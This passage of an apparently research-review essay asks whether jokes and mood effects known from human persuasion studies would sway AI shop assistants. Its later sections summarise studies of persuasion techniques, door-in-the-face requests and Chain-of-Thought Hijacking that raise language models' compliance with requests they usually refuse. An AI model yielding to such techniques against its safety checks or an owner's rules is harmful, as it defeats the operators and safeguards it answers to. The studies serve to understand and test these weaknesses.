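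They reproduced only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. The argument-strength test measures an interaction, since it tests whether amusement changes the gap between strong and weak arguments. Going by these rates, it is safer to predict that a joke makes a model more agreeable than that it makes the model less careful with arguments.

The models' effects were also about two to three times as large as the human ones. If humor followed the same pattern, a human r of .13 would become roughly .26 to .37 in a model. This is only an illustration, since an average over 156 experiments may not apply to humor.

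Models produced statistically significant effects in 68% to 83% of the experiments in which people had shown none. Cui and colleagues note that models give less noisy data, which makes small differences easier to detect. Even so, models responded to the experimenters' changes about as often when people had not responded as when they had. A human finding may therefore predict the direction of a model's response better than it predicts whether the model will respond at all. If a joke shifts a model's answers, that alone is weak evidence that the model has inherited anything from human psychology, because models react to many changes in a prompt.

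How well models match people also depends on which human results a researcher uses. *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, by Wong and Maier, compared models with Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments on new participants. In the pilot results, models agreed with the project in 7.7% of studies without an assigned personality and in 37.5% with varied personas. Even among effects that the project had confirmed in people, the rates were 16.7% and 55.6%. These are early figures for selected studies, but they are much lower than Cui and colleagues' rates. One possible reason is that Cui and colleagues compared models with published results, some of which the models may have read.

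### Seven persuasion techniques on three models

The experiment by Meincke and colleagues comes closest to the sock shop because it measures whether a model grants a request. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, using requests that models often refuse. For each of seven persuasion principles, they wrote a prompt that used the principle and a matched control that did not. They ran both versions 500 times for each combination of model, request and principle. Another AI model rated the answers, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people.

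Compliance rose overall from 35.3% to 51.3% (an r of about .16), but the effect varied widely between principles. The last column below gives the r calculated from each pair of rounded rates.

| Principle in Meincke and colleagues | Control | With the principle | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (agreeing to something smaller first) | 47% | 83% | .38 |
| Unity (belonging to the same group) | 23% | 45% | .23 |
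| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% | .20 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | .11 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | .09 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | .08 |
| Reciprocity (returning a favor) | 24% | 31% | .08 |

All 21 combinations of model and principle showed a rise, and 19 were statistically significant. This is the best evidence that a human influence technique can work on a model that reasons before it answers. It does not show how much the reasoning helped, because all three models reasoned throughout. An earlier study by the same group found a rise of almost 39 points, but it used an older model without reasoning and an easier request, so several things could explain the difference.

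Humor was not one of the seven principles. Liking is the closest, since a joke can make someone likable, but the liking prompts used praise. One model wrote in its reasoning, "The user is trying to butter me up." If a joke worked only by making the customer more likable, seven percentage points would be a reasonable first guess for its effect on similar requests. A researcher would need about 560 conversations with the joke and 560 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

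Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of techniques, because the results depend heavily on how they wrote each prompt. In their published example of commitment, for instance, the model first answers an easier request, while the control contains only the main request. The two versions therefore differ by an entire exchange as well as in whether they use commitment.

### A technique that backfires on some models

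Meincke and colleagues call the models' behavior "parahuman", meaning that models respond to social persuasion much as people do, despite lacking human experience. If that were a general rule, other well-established techniques for persuading people should work on models too. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested one of the best known.

Someone using the door-in-the-face technique asks for too much, gets a refusal and then asks for what they really wanted. In the original field experiment, 50% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. The average effect across later human studies is smaller, with an r of about .07 to .15.

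Jordan gave nine models from three companies 60 requests for an opinion, each asking the model to name one institution that deserved some criticism. In one version, the model received only this request. In another, it first refused a much more extreme request, which demanded a ranking of every such institution and insults for anyone who disagreed. Another version began with an ordinary factual question on the same subject that the model could answer. Each model had 600 conversations per version.

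| Model in Jordan's experiment | Direct request | After refusing a larger request | After a factual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | 10.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | 0.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
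| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

The technique raised compliance in four models, all made by Anthropic. It made no significant difference to GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash, and it lowered compliance by 15.5 to 23.0 points in GPT-5.6 sol, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed to the direct request at similar rates, but the technique raised compliance in Opus 5 and lowered it in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

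The technique did not significantly help with any of the three models that Meincke and colleagues had tested, though someone who had seen only their 21 positive results would probably have expected it to work on all nine models. The word "parahuman" fits their results, but it would have been a poor guide to the next experiment. The effect sizes were not very close to human ones either. The rise in Opus 5 is equivalent to an r of about .37, more than twice the top of the human range.

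One part of the human pattern did appear in all nine models. They were more willing to grant the smaller request after refusing a larger version of it than after refusing an extreme request on an unrelated subject. The difference ranged from 0.7 to 22.8 points, so the concession seems to matter in every model. The effect of refusing anything at all varied by model. An unrelated refusal raised compliance by 16.8 points in Opus 5 and lowered it by 30.5 in Haiku 4.5.

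The type of request also mattered. When Jordan used requests from public tests of refusal, most of which asked for something usable such as instructions or code, the technique did not significantly increase compliance in any model, and compliance in Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points. The main results come from 60 requests written to a single template, so they are weak evidence about requests in general. They are enough to show that a human technique can raise compliance in one model and lower it in another.

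The factual question is the most relevant part for humor because a joke sent in its own message also adds an exchange before the request. The question lowered compliance in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points, more than twice the seven-point rise that Meincke and colleagues found for liking. If a customer jokes, gets a reply and then asks for a discount, the extra exchange could lower the chance of success by more than the joke raises it. An experimenter who compared this only with a direct request might conclude that jokes reduce compliance, even though an equally long exchange without a joke, such as one about sock sizes, would have had the same effect. A fair test needs both the direct request and the joke-free exchange as separate controls.

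### The same outcome through a different mechanism

Even where a model responds as people do, it may do so for different reasons. Psychologists still disagree about why the door-in-the-face technique works on people. Proposed explanations include guilt and a felt duty to answer one concession with another. Jordan suggests that a model may instead be staying consistent with its own previous message. A model that refused to rank institutions because nobody could do so objectively can still offer a hedged opinion without contradicting itself, but one that refused to write something harmful would contradict itself by writing a shorter version.

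The claim that an outcome transfers from people to models is weaker than the claim that its mechanism does. The outcome transfers if a joke makes both people and models more likely to give a discount. For the mechanism to transfer, the joke also has to work in the same way in both, for example because amusement lowers the confidence that the listener wants before deciding.

The two claims predict different things. If a model gives discounts because something like amusement affects its judgment, a funnier joke should usually work better than a feeble one. If it has only learned that shopkeepers in stories are generous after jokes, a feeble joke might work just as well if the text clearly marks it as a joke. A note that everyone in the shop was laughing might work without any joke. These predictions are inferences, but they would be easy to test.

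Looking inside a model can help predict what it will do, but finding the right internal state is not enough. People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper than after a settled loss. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) asked models to choose bets after both kinds of loss. The models' bets changed with the description, but not in the way that people's do. In Google's small open-weight model Gemma 3 4B, the researchers found a direction in the internal activity that distinguished paper outcomes from settled ones, including in prompts they had not used to find it. Strengthening or weakening that direction did not reliably change the bets.

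The model therefore represented the distinction but apparently did not use it to choose. The same could be true of humor. An emotion vector for amusement might become active whenever a customer jokes, yet have no influence on the discount. To find out, researchers would have to change the vector's strength and see whether the model's answers changed.

A shopkeeper may care only about the outcome, but the mechanism matters for predicting untested cases because it determines when the outcome should disappear. Human amusement, for example, fades within minutes, so its effect on a later request should fade too. But a joke stays in the text of a conversation, so a model that responds to the text might still respond to the joke an hour later.

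### Patterns that are visible in writing

These results suggest that, as a rough rule, a human effect is more likely to transfer to a model when both the cue and the response appear in ordinary writing. This is an inference from how models learn, and nobody has tested it in general.

A joke followed by a concession meets the criterion. Dialogue can show the joke, the laugh and the lower price within a few lines, so a model that predicts the next line can learn the connection. It is also easy to find writing in which people agree to something small and then to something larger. This technique, called commitment, had the largest effect in Meincke and colleagues' experiment.

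Other effects appear only when a researcher compares groups. For example, amused readers distinguish less sharply between strong and weak arguments, but each reader in such an experiment sees one set of arguments in one mood, so no single reader's responses show the effect. Similarly, a story can show a cheerful man accepting a silly argument, but not how he would have judged a good one, or the same one on a gloomy day. A model could still pick up the effect indirectly, from many such scenes or from journal articles that describe the experiments. Bose's results with Llama 3.3 70B suggest that what a model learns from descriptions of an experiment may not extend much beyond that experiment.

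Two results count against relying too heavily on the criterion. Characters in stories often go along with the crowd, but Bose's models almost never did so unless the prompt named the experiment. Haggling is at least as visible in text, since any market scene may include someone who asks too much and settles for less, yet that technique backfired on three of Jordan's models. A model can learn a pattern that is visible in text, but visibility doesn't determine which version it learns, since some hagglers get a bargain and others get thrown out, or what post-training does to it.

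Researchers could test the criterion on a model with public training data, such as OLMo, one of the two models that Itzhak and colleagues used. They could count how often jokes come before concessions and before refusals in that data, then do the same for praise, favors and appeals to authority. If the criterion is right, the cues that most often come before concessions should also have the largest effects on the base model. Running the same prompts on the base and post-trained versions would show which of those effects remain after post-training.

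## Humor as a distraction from objections

One explanation of why jokes might persuade is that understanding them takes mental effort. The listener has to work out how the punchline fits with what came before, and because attention is limited, this leaves less capacity for counterarguing. The listener then raises fewer objections to the message and is more likely to agree with it.

A customer might ask a human shop assistant for a discount on socks because it is Tuesday, and phrase the request as an elaborate pun. An assistant who is still working out the pun may not notice that the day is no reason for a discount. The distraction might not work, though, because many jokes take almost no effort to understand, some listeners have no objections to begin with, and people can think of fewer objections without agreeing any more.

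The distraction explanation is harder to apply to language models than a learned link between jokes and favors, because it depends on a limit of the human mind that a model may not have.

### Weak arguments should gain and strong ones should lose

If a joke works by distracting people, it should help only some messages. In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (Petty, Wells and Brock, 1976), students listened to a message with strong or weak arguments while recording Xs that flashed on a screen. Distraction made students agree more with the weak message and less with the strong one.

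The proposed explanation is that distraction interrupts whatever the listener would otherwise be thinking. This makes weak arguments more persuasive, because they mostly provoke objections, and strong arguments less persuasive, because they mostly provoke supporting thoughts.

The table below uses invented numbers. Each listener would normally have ten thoughts about the message, and agreement depends on the number of supporting thoughts minus the number of objections.

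| Invented example | Weak arguments | Strong arguments |
|---|---|---|
| No distraction | 2 − 8 = −6 | 8 − 2 = +6 |
| Distraction halves all thoughts | 1 − 4 = −3 | 4 − 1 = +3 |
| Something halves only the objections | 2 − 4 = −2 | 8 − 1 = +7 |

The middle row shows what Petty, Wells and Brock's account predicts. The bottom row is closer to the popular idea that a joke gets a message past people's defenses. The gap between strong and weak arguments shrinks from 12 to 6 in one row and to 9 in the other, so a smaller gap is consistent with both accounts. They differ on strong arguments, which become less persuasive if distraction interrupts all thoughts and more persuasive if it removes only objections.

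This comparison is harder to interpret if the joke also makes people like the speaker. If that liking adds four points to both figures in the middle row, the strong arguments end up at +7 there too. An experimenter would then have to count people's thoughts to see whether the joke had reduced supporting thoughts as well as objections.

Later experiments found that distracted people relied more on their feelings at the time when they judged a proposal. When people had more time to think about the message, distraction no longer changed how much the strength of the arguments affected their judgment.

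### Late-night jokes and the search for flaws

The communication researcher Dannagal Young applied the distraction idea to political comedy in *The Privileged Role of the Late-Night Joke* (2008), which linked late-night jokes to lower scrutiny of the claims in them. Young attributed this to the effort viewers put into working out what a comedian means from what is said, which leaves less effort for scrutinizing the argument.

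*Humor Works in Funny Ways* (LaMarre, Landreville and colleagues, 2014) contrasts Young's account with Robin Nabi and colleagues' idea that viewers dismiss the message as just a joke. In Nabi's account, viewers could weigh the argument but don't bother, whereas in Young's they would have trouble doing so even if they wanted to.

Young's account implies that people should scrutinize a message less when its jokes are harder to understand. In a 2009 experiment, 188 people watched clips in which Jon Stewart, then the host of *The Daily Show*, mocked American policy toward Iraq with either simple sarcasm or more complex irony. The irony led to less scrutiny of the message's premises than the sarcasm did, but the two did not differ in how much they shifted attitudes.

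LaMarre, Young and colleagues ran two experiments on the same question. In the first, 94 students watched one of three cartoons. In a gentle one, animals such as Co-pay Cobra and Denial Crocodile made fun of health insurance. In a biting one, grim stick figures argued for government-run health care. A control group watched *Tom and Jerry*. Students who watched the biting cartoon reported the most difficulty thinking about the political points. They also reported looking for flaws in its arguments less than the control group did, averaging 2.67 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 for the control group.

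That second comparison is odd because viewers of the *Tom and Jerry* cartoon rated themselves highest on looking for flaws in the political arguments, although the cartoon contained none. LaMarre and colleagues measured scrutiny with only this question, so it is hard to say what the difference means. They also concede that the stick figures were grim enough to be taken for a plain argument without satire.

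Their second experiment used three real television clips from the same evening in June 2012. The two political clips covered the Supreme Court's decision to uphold the health care law known as Obamacare. The table gives average ratings from 168 viewers, again on five-point scales.

| Clip | Laughed | Hard to think about the arguments | Looked for flaws | Supported the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Daily Show* (gentle satire) | 3.74 | 2.28 | 3.16 | 3.40 |
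| *The Colbert Report* (biting satire) | 3.26 | 3.64 | 2.10 | 2.99 |
| *The Tonight Show* (no politics) | 3.81 | 2.75 | 2.39 | 3.06 |

The results fit the first half of Young's account well. Viewers of *The Colbert Report* had the most trouble with the arguments and looked for flaws much less than viewers of *The Daily Show*. The results fit the second half poorly, because viewers of *The Daily Show* looked for flaws the most and also supported the law the most. LaMarre and colleagues conclude that "something else must be going on here."

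One possible explanation is that some viewers missed the irony. Stephen Colbert plays a conservative host who rages against the law, so those viewers would have heard an argument against it. LaMarre and colleagues also suggest that his satire may be too difficult for some audiences.

Across all viewers, those who looked for more flaws agreed less with the Court's decision, even after LaMarre and colleagues adjusted for political ideology. This link is weak evidence that fewer objections cause more agreement, because people with the same ideology can differ over a ruling, and those who already dislike it have more reason to look for flaws in the case for it. The biting clips were also less funny in both experiments. If they lowered scrutiny by being hard to follow, a confusing lecture might have lowered it too.

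### A joke compared with a sum

To test whether humor distracts people in some special way, an experimenter must compare it with something equally distracting that isn't funny. The psychologist Madelijn Strick and three colleagues did this in *Those who laugh are defenseless* (2012), which reports three experiments on university students.

*Humour reduces our resistance to aggressive marketing* (Jarrett, 2012) describes an experiment with 86 Dutch students and 12 foreign brands of peppermint. To put half the students on their guard, the researchers said they were working with a cunning supermarket manager who planned to bombard students with advertising and might even use subliminal messages. Each brand then appeared beside a funny text, a pleasant but unfunny text, a simple math problem or a neutral text.

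Three minutes later, the students took a test of what they associated with each brand. A brand flashed up before each word, and the students sorted the word as positive or negative as quickly as they could. If a brand has bad associations, people should recognize negative words faster after seeing it. Students who were on their guard tended to form negative associations, but this depended on the text beside the brand.

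| Text beside the brand | Effect on negative associations in wary students | Effect on positive associations |
|---|---|---|
| Funny | Prevented them | Added some |
| Math problem | Prevented them | None |
| Pleasant but unfunny | Did not prevent them | Added some |
| Plain neutral | Did not prevent them | None |

A funny text therefore had two separate effects, one through distraction and one through good feeling. Distraction kept the students' resistance from lowering their opinion of the brand, and a math problem was distracting enough to do this. Good feeling raised their opinion of the brand whether or not they were resistant, but it did not remove the effect of resistance.

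In another of the experiments, students saw energy drink brands paired with pictures and said how many discount coupons they wanted for each brand. Good feeling and distraction affected their preferences separately. Students generally preferred brands they had seen with pleasant pictures, funny or not, and wary students also favored brands paired with distracting pictures, including neutral ones.

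This experiment is the best evidence that a joke can disarm resistance by distracting people, but it is narrower than the title suggests. The peppermints came with no arguments, so the students had nothing to refute, and the experiment couldn't test whether a joke makes strong arguments less persuasive. The students' resistance was a general suspicion that took only seconds to affect their view of a brand, whereas counterarguing is slower and more deliberate.

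Jarrett reports that students also remembered brands less well when they had seen them with funny texts or pictures. This is more consistent with humor interfering with everything presented alongside it than with humor interfering only with objections.

Advertising research as a whole suggests that distraction plays a modest role. The 2009 meta-analysis of humor in advertising found no evidence that jokes change people's negative thoughts. But a 2011 analysis, which used meta-analytic data to compare possible causal chains, found that humor reduced negative thoughts about the advertisement by distracting people from counterarguing. It also found that humor reduced thinking about the brand, including its main benefits, and that humor worked most strongly through feelings. The two results are compatible if the drop in objections is real but small, or if other effects of humor hide it in a simple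 average.

### Three hundred pennies

The experiments described so far measured opinions, associations and preferences. Distraction may also make people more likely to agree to a request, and the best-known evidence for this comes from a sales pitch that was odd but not very funny.

Davis and Knowles (1999), in *A disrupt-then-reframe technique of social influence*, sold note cards door to door for a local charity. In the disrupt-then-reframe script, the seller gave the price as "300 pennies" instead of three dollars and immediately added, "It's a bargain." Householders bought more cards after hearing this. In the last of four studies, each seller knew only one script, so they could not have favored the new technique. A later meta-analysis also found that the technique increases compliance.

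Davis and Knowles assumed that people at the door would like to help the charity but resist spending money and going along with a stranger's plans. This technique is supposed to interrupt that resistance so that what the seller says next has more effect, whereas many other techniques add reasons to say yes.

The second and third studies compared the parts of the script. Neither the odd price nor the bargain line was enough on its own, and their order mattered. If distraction alone explained the effect, the odd price should have raised sales by itself.

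Three later experiments suggested a different explanation, that the odd phrase slightly confuses people and they accept the line that follows because it clears up the confusion. In these experiments, the technique raised supermarket sales, students' willingness to pay to join an interest group, and student support for higher tuition. It worked better on people with a stronger need for closure, meaning a dislike of leaving things unresolved.

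If the technique works by interrupting people, a joke should help any request that comes straight after it. But if it works because confused people want closure, a joke may not help, since the punchline usually clears up the confusion before the request arrives. None of these studies tested a joke in place of the pennies, so the technique is only indirect evidence about humor.

### A helmet slogan and reactance

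Some resistance to persuasion comes from reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that a message seems to threaten. Psychologists usually measure reactance as a combination of anger and counterarguing, so if humor suppresses objections, it should also lower reactance.

In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Can Humor Decrease Reactance to Behavioral Interventions?*, Pechmann (2025) tested this with 104 people and two versions of a poster about bicycle helmets. One read "Strap it like it's hot!", a play on a Snoop Dogg song, and the other read "Protect your head!" Both carried the same warning about deadly accidents and told people not to be reckless.

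The funny slogan had no detectable effect on reactance (p = .89). People who saw it felt slightly less pressured, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). The result did not depend on how much people cared about helmets.

This null result is weak evidence against the distraction hypothesis. People rated the funny poster only about one point funnier on a seven-point scale. Average reactance was 2.36 out of 7, which left little for humor to reduce. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects at least about twice the size of humor's average effect on persuasion. The slogan's joke also takes about a second to understand, so it shouldn't distract anyone for long.

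The earlier results that Pechmann reviews are also mixed. In one study, humor lowered reactance indirectly, by reducing the fear that a message caused. In another, it helped only when people could choose what kind of message to see. In research on vaccination campaigns, a joke before the threatening part lowered reactance to COVID-19 messages among people with little trust in vaccines. For flu messages, a joke worked only when it came after the threat, and it worked among people with more trust.

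### What a joke could crowd out of a model

A person puzzling over a joke may stop thinking about the argument, but a model has no working memory that a joke fills in this way. When a typical chatbot produces each word, it can draw on the whole prompt, including an argument made before the joke and an owner's instruction given before both.

It does so through a calculation called attention, which the model repeats many times for each word. In each calculation, every earlier piece of text *i* gets a score *s*, and the model converts the scores into weights:

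*weight of i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))*

The weights in each calculation add up to 1, so any weight that goes to a joke has to come from the rest of the text. Suppose the customer's argument has a weight of 0.6 and the owner's rule against discounts has 0.4. If an added joke gets a weight of 0.2, the argument falls to 0.48 and the rule to 0.32. Both lose a fifth of their weight, so the ratio between them is still three to two.

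This resembles the middle row of the table of invented thoughts, where distraction weakens everything in proportion. The formula doesn't weaken the rule more than the argument. A real model is more complicated, because it can learn to give irrelevant text almost no weight, and a joke can change the scores of the text around it. But if a joke suppresses objections in particular, the cause must be something the model has learned, since a shortage of room would weaken the argument too.

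Reasoning gives a model something like extra time. Before it answers, it can write out the argument, look for problems and reread the owner's rule. In people, extra time removed the effect of distraction on how much they relied on argument strength, so we might expect reasoning models to be hard to distract.

### Irrelevant sentences and reasoning models

Experiments on mathematics problems show that irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy even when it fits easily in the model's context window. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues added a sentence or clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, a man picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted these five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 17.5 points in o1-preview, an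 early reasoning model from OpenAI.

The added text doesn't have to look relevant. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) attached unrelated sentences to mathematics problems, such as one saying that cats sleep for most of their lives. That sentence more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The full set of sentences raised the chance by over 300% in reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. A 300% increase would take a model from, say, 2% wrong answers to 8%, so it could still solve most of the problems. The researchers had searched for sentences that caused errors in another model, so a typical remark about cats should cause fewer errors.

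More reasoning does not reliably help models ignore distractions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues gave models simple counting questions with distracting details. In one example, the model essentially has to count the fruits when someone has an apple and an orange, but the question includes an irrelevant probability about the variety of apple. Claude models became more distracted as they reasoned for longer, while OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractors better. In people, by contrast, extra time to think removed the effect of distraction.

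All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may be harder to distract. More fundamentally, a mathematics problem has no objections to suppress. The kiwi error doesn't look like crowding out either, because the model noticed the irrelevant detail and used it. The equivalent in the sock shop would be an assistant that has no shortage of attention but treats a customer's joke about having ten toes as a reason for ten percent off.

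Research on refusals offers the closest parallel to a distracted person failing to object. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) placed harmful requests after long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving. Four reasoning models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic complied in 94% to 100% of cases. Inside models, the researchers found that the long puzzle reasoning drew attention away from the harmful part of the request and weakened the internal signals involved in checking its safety. The model still understood the request well enough to carry it out, so the puzzles impaired the safety check more than the model's understanding of the request.

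That result shows that harmless text can make a model less likely to refuse a request, even when the request itself is unchanged, but it doesn't show that a joke can do the same. The puzzles were long, the researchers designed the prompts to defeat refusals, and a pun gives a model very little to work through. A short, harmless addition can also have the opposite effect. In Jordan's experiment on door-in-the-face requests, an ordinary factual question before the main request made all nine models less likely to comply.

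A direct test would combine features of the human experiments by giving a model strong or weak arguments for the same proposal, each with a joke, a math problem of the same length, a pleasant remark or nothing extra. The model would then rate the proposal and list its thoughts about it. If the joke has no more effect than the math problem, its effect comes from distraction rather than humor. If the model lists fewer objections after the joke but just as many supporting points, the joke is suppressing objections in particular.

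Until someone runs such a test, the evidence better supports the prediction that a joke may crowd out or muddle any relevant content. No study has yet shown that jokes selectively suppress a model's objections. If distraction is a joke's only effect, it might help a customer who has only a weak reason for a discount, such as that it's Tuesday, but it should hurt one who has a good reason, such as a hole in one of the socks.

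## Amusement, good mood and the weighing of arguments

Distraction should end soon after the punchline, but the good mood a joke produces can last into the next message. Someone who has just laughed may read a sales pitch differently, even if the pitch is unrelated to the joke. Psychologists have studied such effects since the 1980s, often with the argument-strength test. Their best-known finding is that happy people distinguish less between strong and weak arguments than people in a neutral or sad mood.

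It is less clear why this happens, or whether it applies to every kind of good feeling. Both questions matter for language models, because a model could show the effect for the same reason as people only if something in it functioned as a mood does in people.

### A pleasant memory and a higher fee

Schwarz, Bless and Bohner (1990) review this research, including several of their own experiments, in *Mood and persuasion*. In one experiment, 87 female students at a German university spent 15 minutes describing a pleasant or unpleasant event from their lives. This had a modest effect on their mood, which averaged 7.0 on a nine-point scale after a pleasant memory and 6.1 after an unpleasant one. The students then heard a recording that gave strong or weak arguments for raising a student fee. The experimenters told some students that the study was about understanding language, and told others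 to pay attention to the arguments.

The table shows the average fee, in German marks, that each group recommended. Students who heard no recording recommended 48.44 marks.

| Mood and instructions | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad, study "about language" | 54.00 | 48.75 | 5.25 |
| Happy, study "about language" | 51.11 | 56.43 | −5.32 |
| Sad, told to attend to the arguments | 59.29 | 45.63 | 13.66 |
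| Happy, told to attend to the arguments | 53.98 | 47.78 | 6.20 |

Happy students who thought the study was about language recommended more after the weak arguments than after the strong ones. With only about ten students in each group, the reversal is probably due to chance, and Schwarz and colleagues treat the two figures as equal. The thoughts the students listed fit that reading. Among happy students, 14% of thoughts were favorable after strong arguments and 16% after weak ones, compared with 31% and 6% among sad students.

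Happy students could still tell a good argument from a bad one. When the experimenters asked them to rate the arguments, students in both moods gave the strong ones about 6.0 out of 9 and the weak ones about 3.5. The happy students apparently noticed which arguments were weak but didn't take this into account when they formed an opinion about the fee. When the experimenters told them to attend to the arguments, the strong ones again persuaded them more than the weak ones.

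Something similar may happen when people weigh a reason for a request. In a 1988 field experiment, a woman asked 52 users of a public telephone to let her call first. Some of them had just found a one-mark coin in the booth. Among those who hadn't, 92% agreed when she said she had to reach her boss within five minutes, and 39% agreed when she gave no good reason. Among those who had, 75% and 50% agreed. Finding the coin did not make people more likely to agree overall (63% with the coin, 66% without). Her reason seemed to matter less to those who had found it, but this difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

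A later experiment with 64 students produced a sharper contrast. A woman collecting for charity showed some of them a list with only two previous donors. In this group, 88% of sad students gave when the money would pay for wheelchair ramps, but only 25% gave when it would pay for a separate library for disabled students. Every happy student gave in both cases. When the list of donors was longer, 88% of sad students gave for the library, so sad people use simple cues too. Each figure comes from about eight people.

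### Three explanations

According to the capacity explanation, a good mood brings many pleasant thoughts to mind, which leave less room for thinking about the message. The psychologists Diane Mackie and Leila Worth tested this in 1989 by giving people either just enough time to read a message once or as long as they wanted. With limited time, people in a neutral mood distinguished between strong and weak arguments, but happy people did not. With unlimited time, happy people read longer than people in a neutral mood and distinguished between the arguments just as well. Mackie and Worth concluded that happy people were willing to think but lacked the capacity.

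Schwarz and colleagues suggest another reading, that telling people to take their time also hints that they should think carefully. In their own experiment, the instruction to attend to the arguments helped happy students even though the recording played at a fixed speed, which gave them no extra time to listen. Gasper and Spencer (2018), in *Affective Ingredients*, report that the capacity explanation has since fallen out of favor, partly because later studies found that good feelings may leave capacity unchanged or even increase it.

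Schwarz and colleagues prefer to treat mood as a signal. People take a bad mood as a sign that something is wrong and needs attention. They take a good mood as a sign that all is well, and so rely on general impressions and rules of thumb. Mood has this effect only if people think it is relevant. In an earlier telephone survey, people rated their lives as better on sunny days than on rainy ones. The difference disappeared when the interviewer, who pretended to be calling from another town, first asked about the weather. By the same logic, a listener who knows that a joke caused their good mood may give the mood less weight.

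The third explanation is mood protection. Wegener, Petty and Smith proposed in 1995 that happy people want to stay happy, so they avoid thinking about messages that might spoil their mood. Higher fees and compulsory exams are unwelcome subjects for students, which would explain why happy students gave them so little thought. Happy people should think more about a pleasant message, because doing so helps maintain their mood. In experiments, happy people did scrutinize an uplifting message more closely than sad people did, and a depressing one less closely. This is hard to explain if a good mood always signals that there is no need to think.

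Banas, Turner and Shulman (2012), in *A test of competing hypotheses of the effects of mood on persuasion*, compared mood protection with two rival explanations. Argument strength mattered more to sad people than to happy ones, as in the earlier work. But it was also the best predictor of persuasion overall, so it still mattered considerably to happy people.

The textbook chapter *Do Positive Emotions Always Broaden Our Attention?* describes another hypothesis, that good feelings maintain whatever style of thinking a person is already using because they make that style seem to be working. If so, a cheerful accountant in the middle of an audit would stay careful.

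### A joke before the argument or after it

In most of these experiments, the good mood came before the message. Schwarz and colleagues also describe one in which it came either before the recording or after it, just before the students gave their opinion. The figures are the students' ratings of their approval of the fee increase on a nine-point scale.

| When the mood began | Mood | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
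|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recording | Happy | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Before the recording | Sad | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Before the opinion | Happy | 5.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Before the opinion | Sad | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

A good mood that began after the recording widened the gap. Schwarz and colleagues think happy people simplify in both cases. They skip the details while listening, and when giving an opinion later, they rely on a general impression, such as "those were pretty good arguments", whereas sad people go back over the details and remember some that don't fit.

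They tested this idea with comedy. People first either rated the overall quality of the arguments or counted them, then watched a five-minute clip from *Saturday Night Live*, a neutral clip about corking wine or a sad one about children with cancer. Those who rated the overall quality showed a gap of 2.7 points after the comedy, 2.2 after the wine clip and 1.0 after the sad clip. Those who counted the arguments showed no gap after the comedy (−0.2) but gaps of 1.1 and 1.0 after the other clips. After the comedy, people seem to have relied on an overall verdict if they had already formed one and neglected the details if they hadn't.

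A customer who wants a joke to cover for a weak argument should therefore tell the joke first. A joke told after the shopkeeper has judged the argument poor may give that judgment more weight.

### Six kinds of good feeling

Pleasant memories, coins and comedy clips produce different emotions, though all three might put people in "a good mood". Griskevicius and colleagues therefore compared six positive emotions in two experiments.

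In the first, 398 students wrote about a past experience for up to 12 minutes. The amusement group recalled a joke or a funny event, the awe group recalled seeing a great view for the first time, and the control group recalled doing laundry. Other groups wrote about looking forward to something (anticipatory enthusiasm), feeling full after a good meal (contentment), receiving care (attachment love) or caring for a person or animal (nurturant love). The instructions did not name the emotion, since people may disagree about what a word like "contentment" means. Everyone then read either the strong or the weak arguments for a compulsory final exam.

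In the second experiment, 337 students read either a story of about 500 words that evoked one of four emotions or a neutral story about laundry. They then read a weak essay in favor of harsher grading, supposedly by a distinguished Harvard professor. The table compares each emotion with the neutral groups. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when *p* is below .05. The happiness ratings, from 0 to 6, come from a separate group who did the same writing task.

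| Emotion | Happiness | Weak arguments, first experiment | Strong beat weak, first experiment? | Weak essay, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 4.20 | More persuasive (*p* = .018) | No (*p* = .66) | More persuasive (*p* = .086) |
| Anticipatory enthusiasm | 5.50 | More persuasive (*p* = .055) | No (*p* = .29) | More persuasive (*p* = .042) |
| Attachment love | 3.26 | More persuasive (*p* = .062) | No (*p* = .46) | Not tested |
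| Contentment | 5.00 | No clear difference (*p* = .23) | No (*p* = .29) | Not tested |
| Awe | 5.11 | Less persuasive (*p* = .034) | Yes (*p* < .001) | Less persuasive (*p* = .036) |
| Nurturant love | 3.36 | Less persuasive (*p* = .032) | Yes (*p* < .001) | Less persuasive (*p* = .031) |
| Neutral | 2.12 | | Yes (*p* = .01) | |

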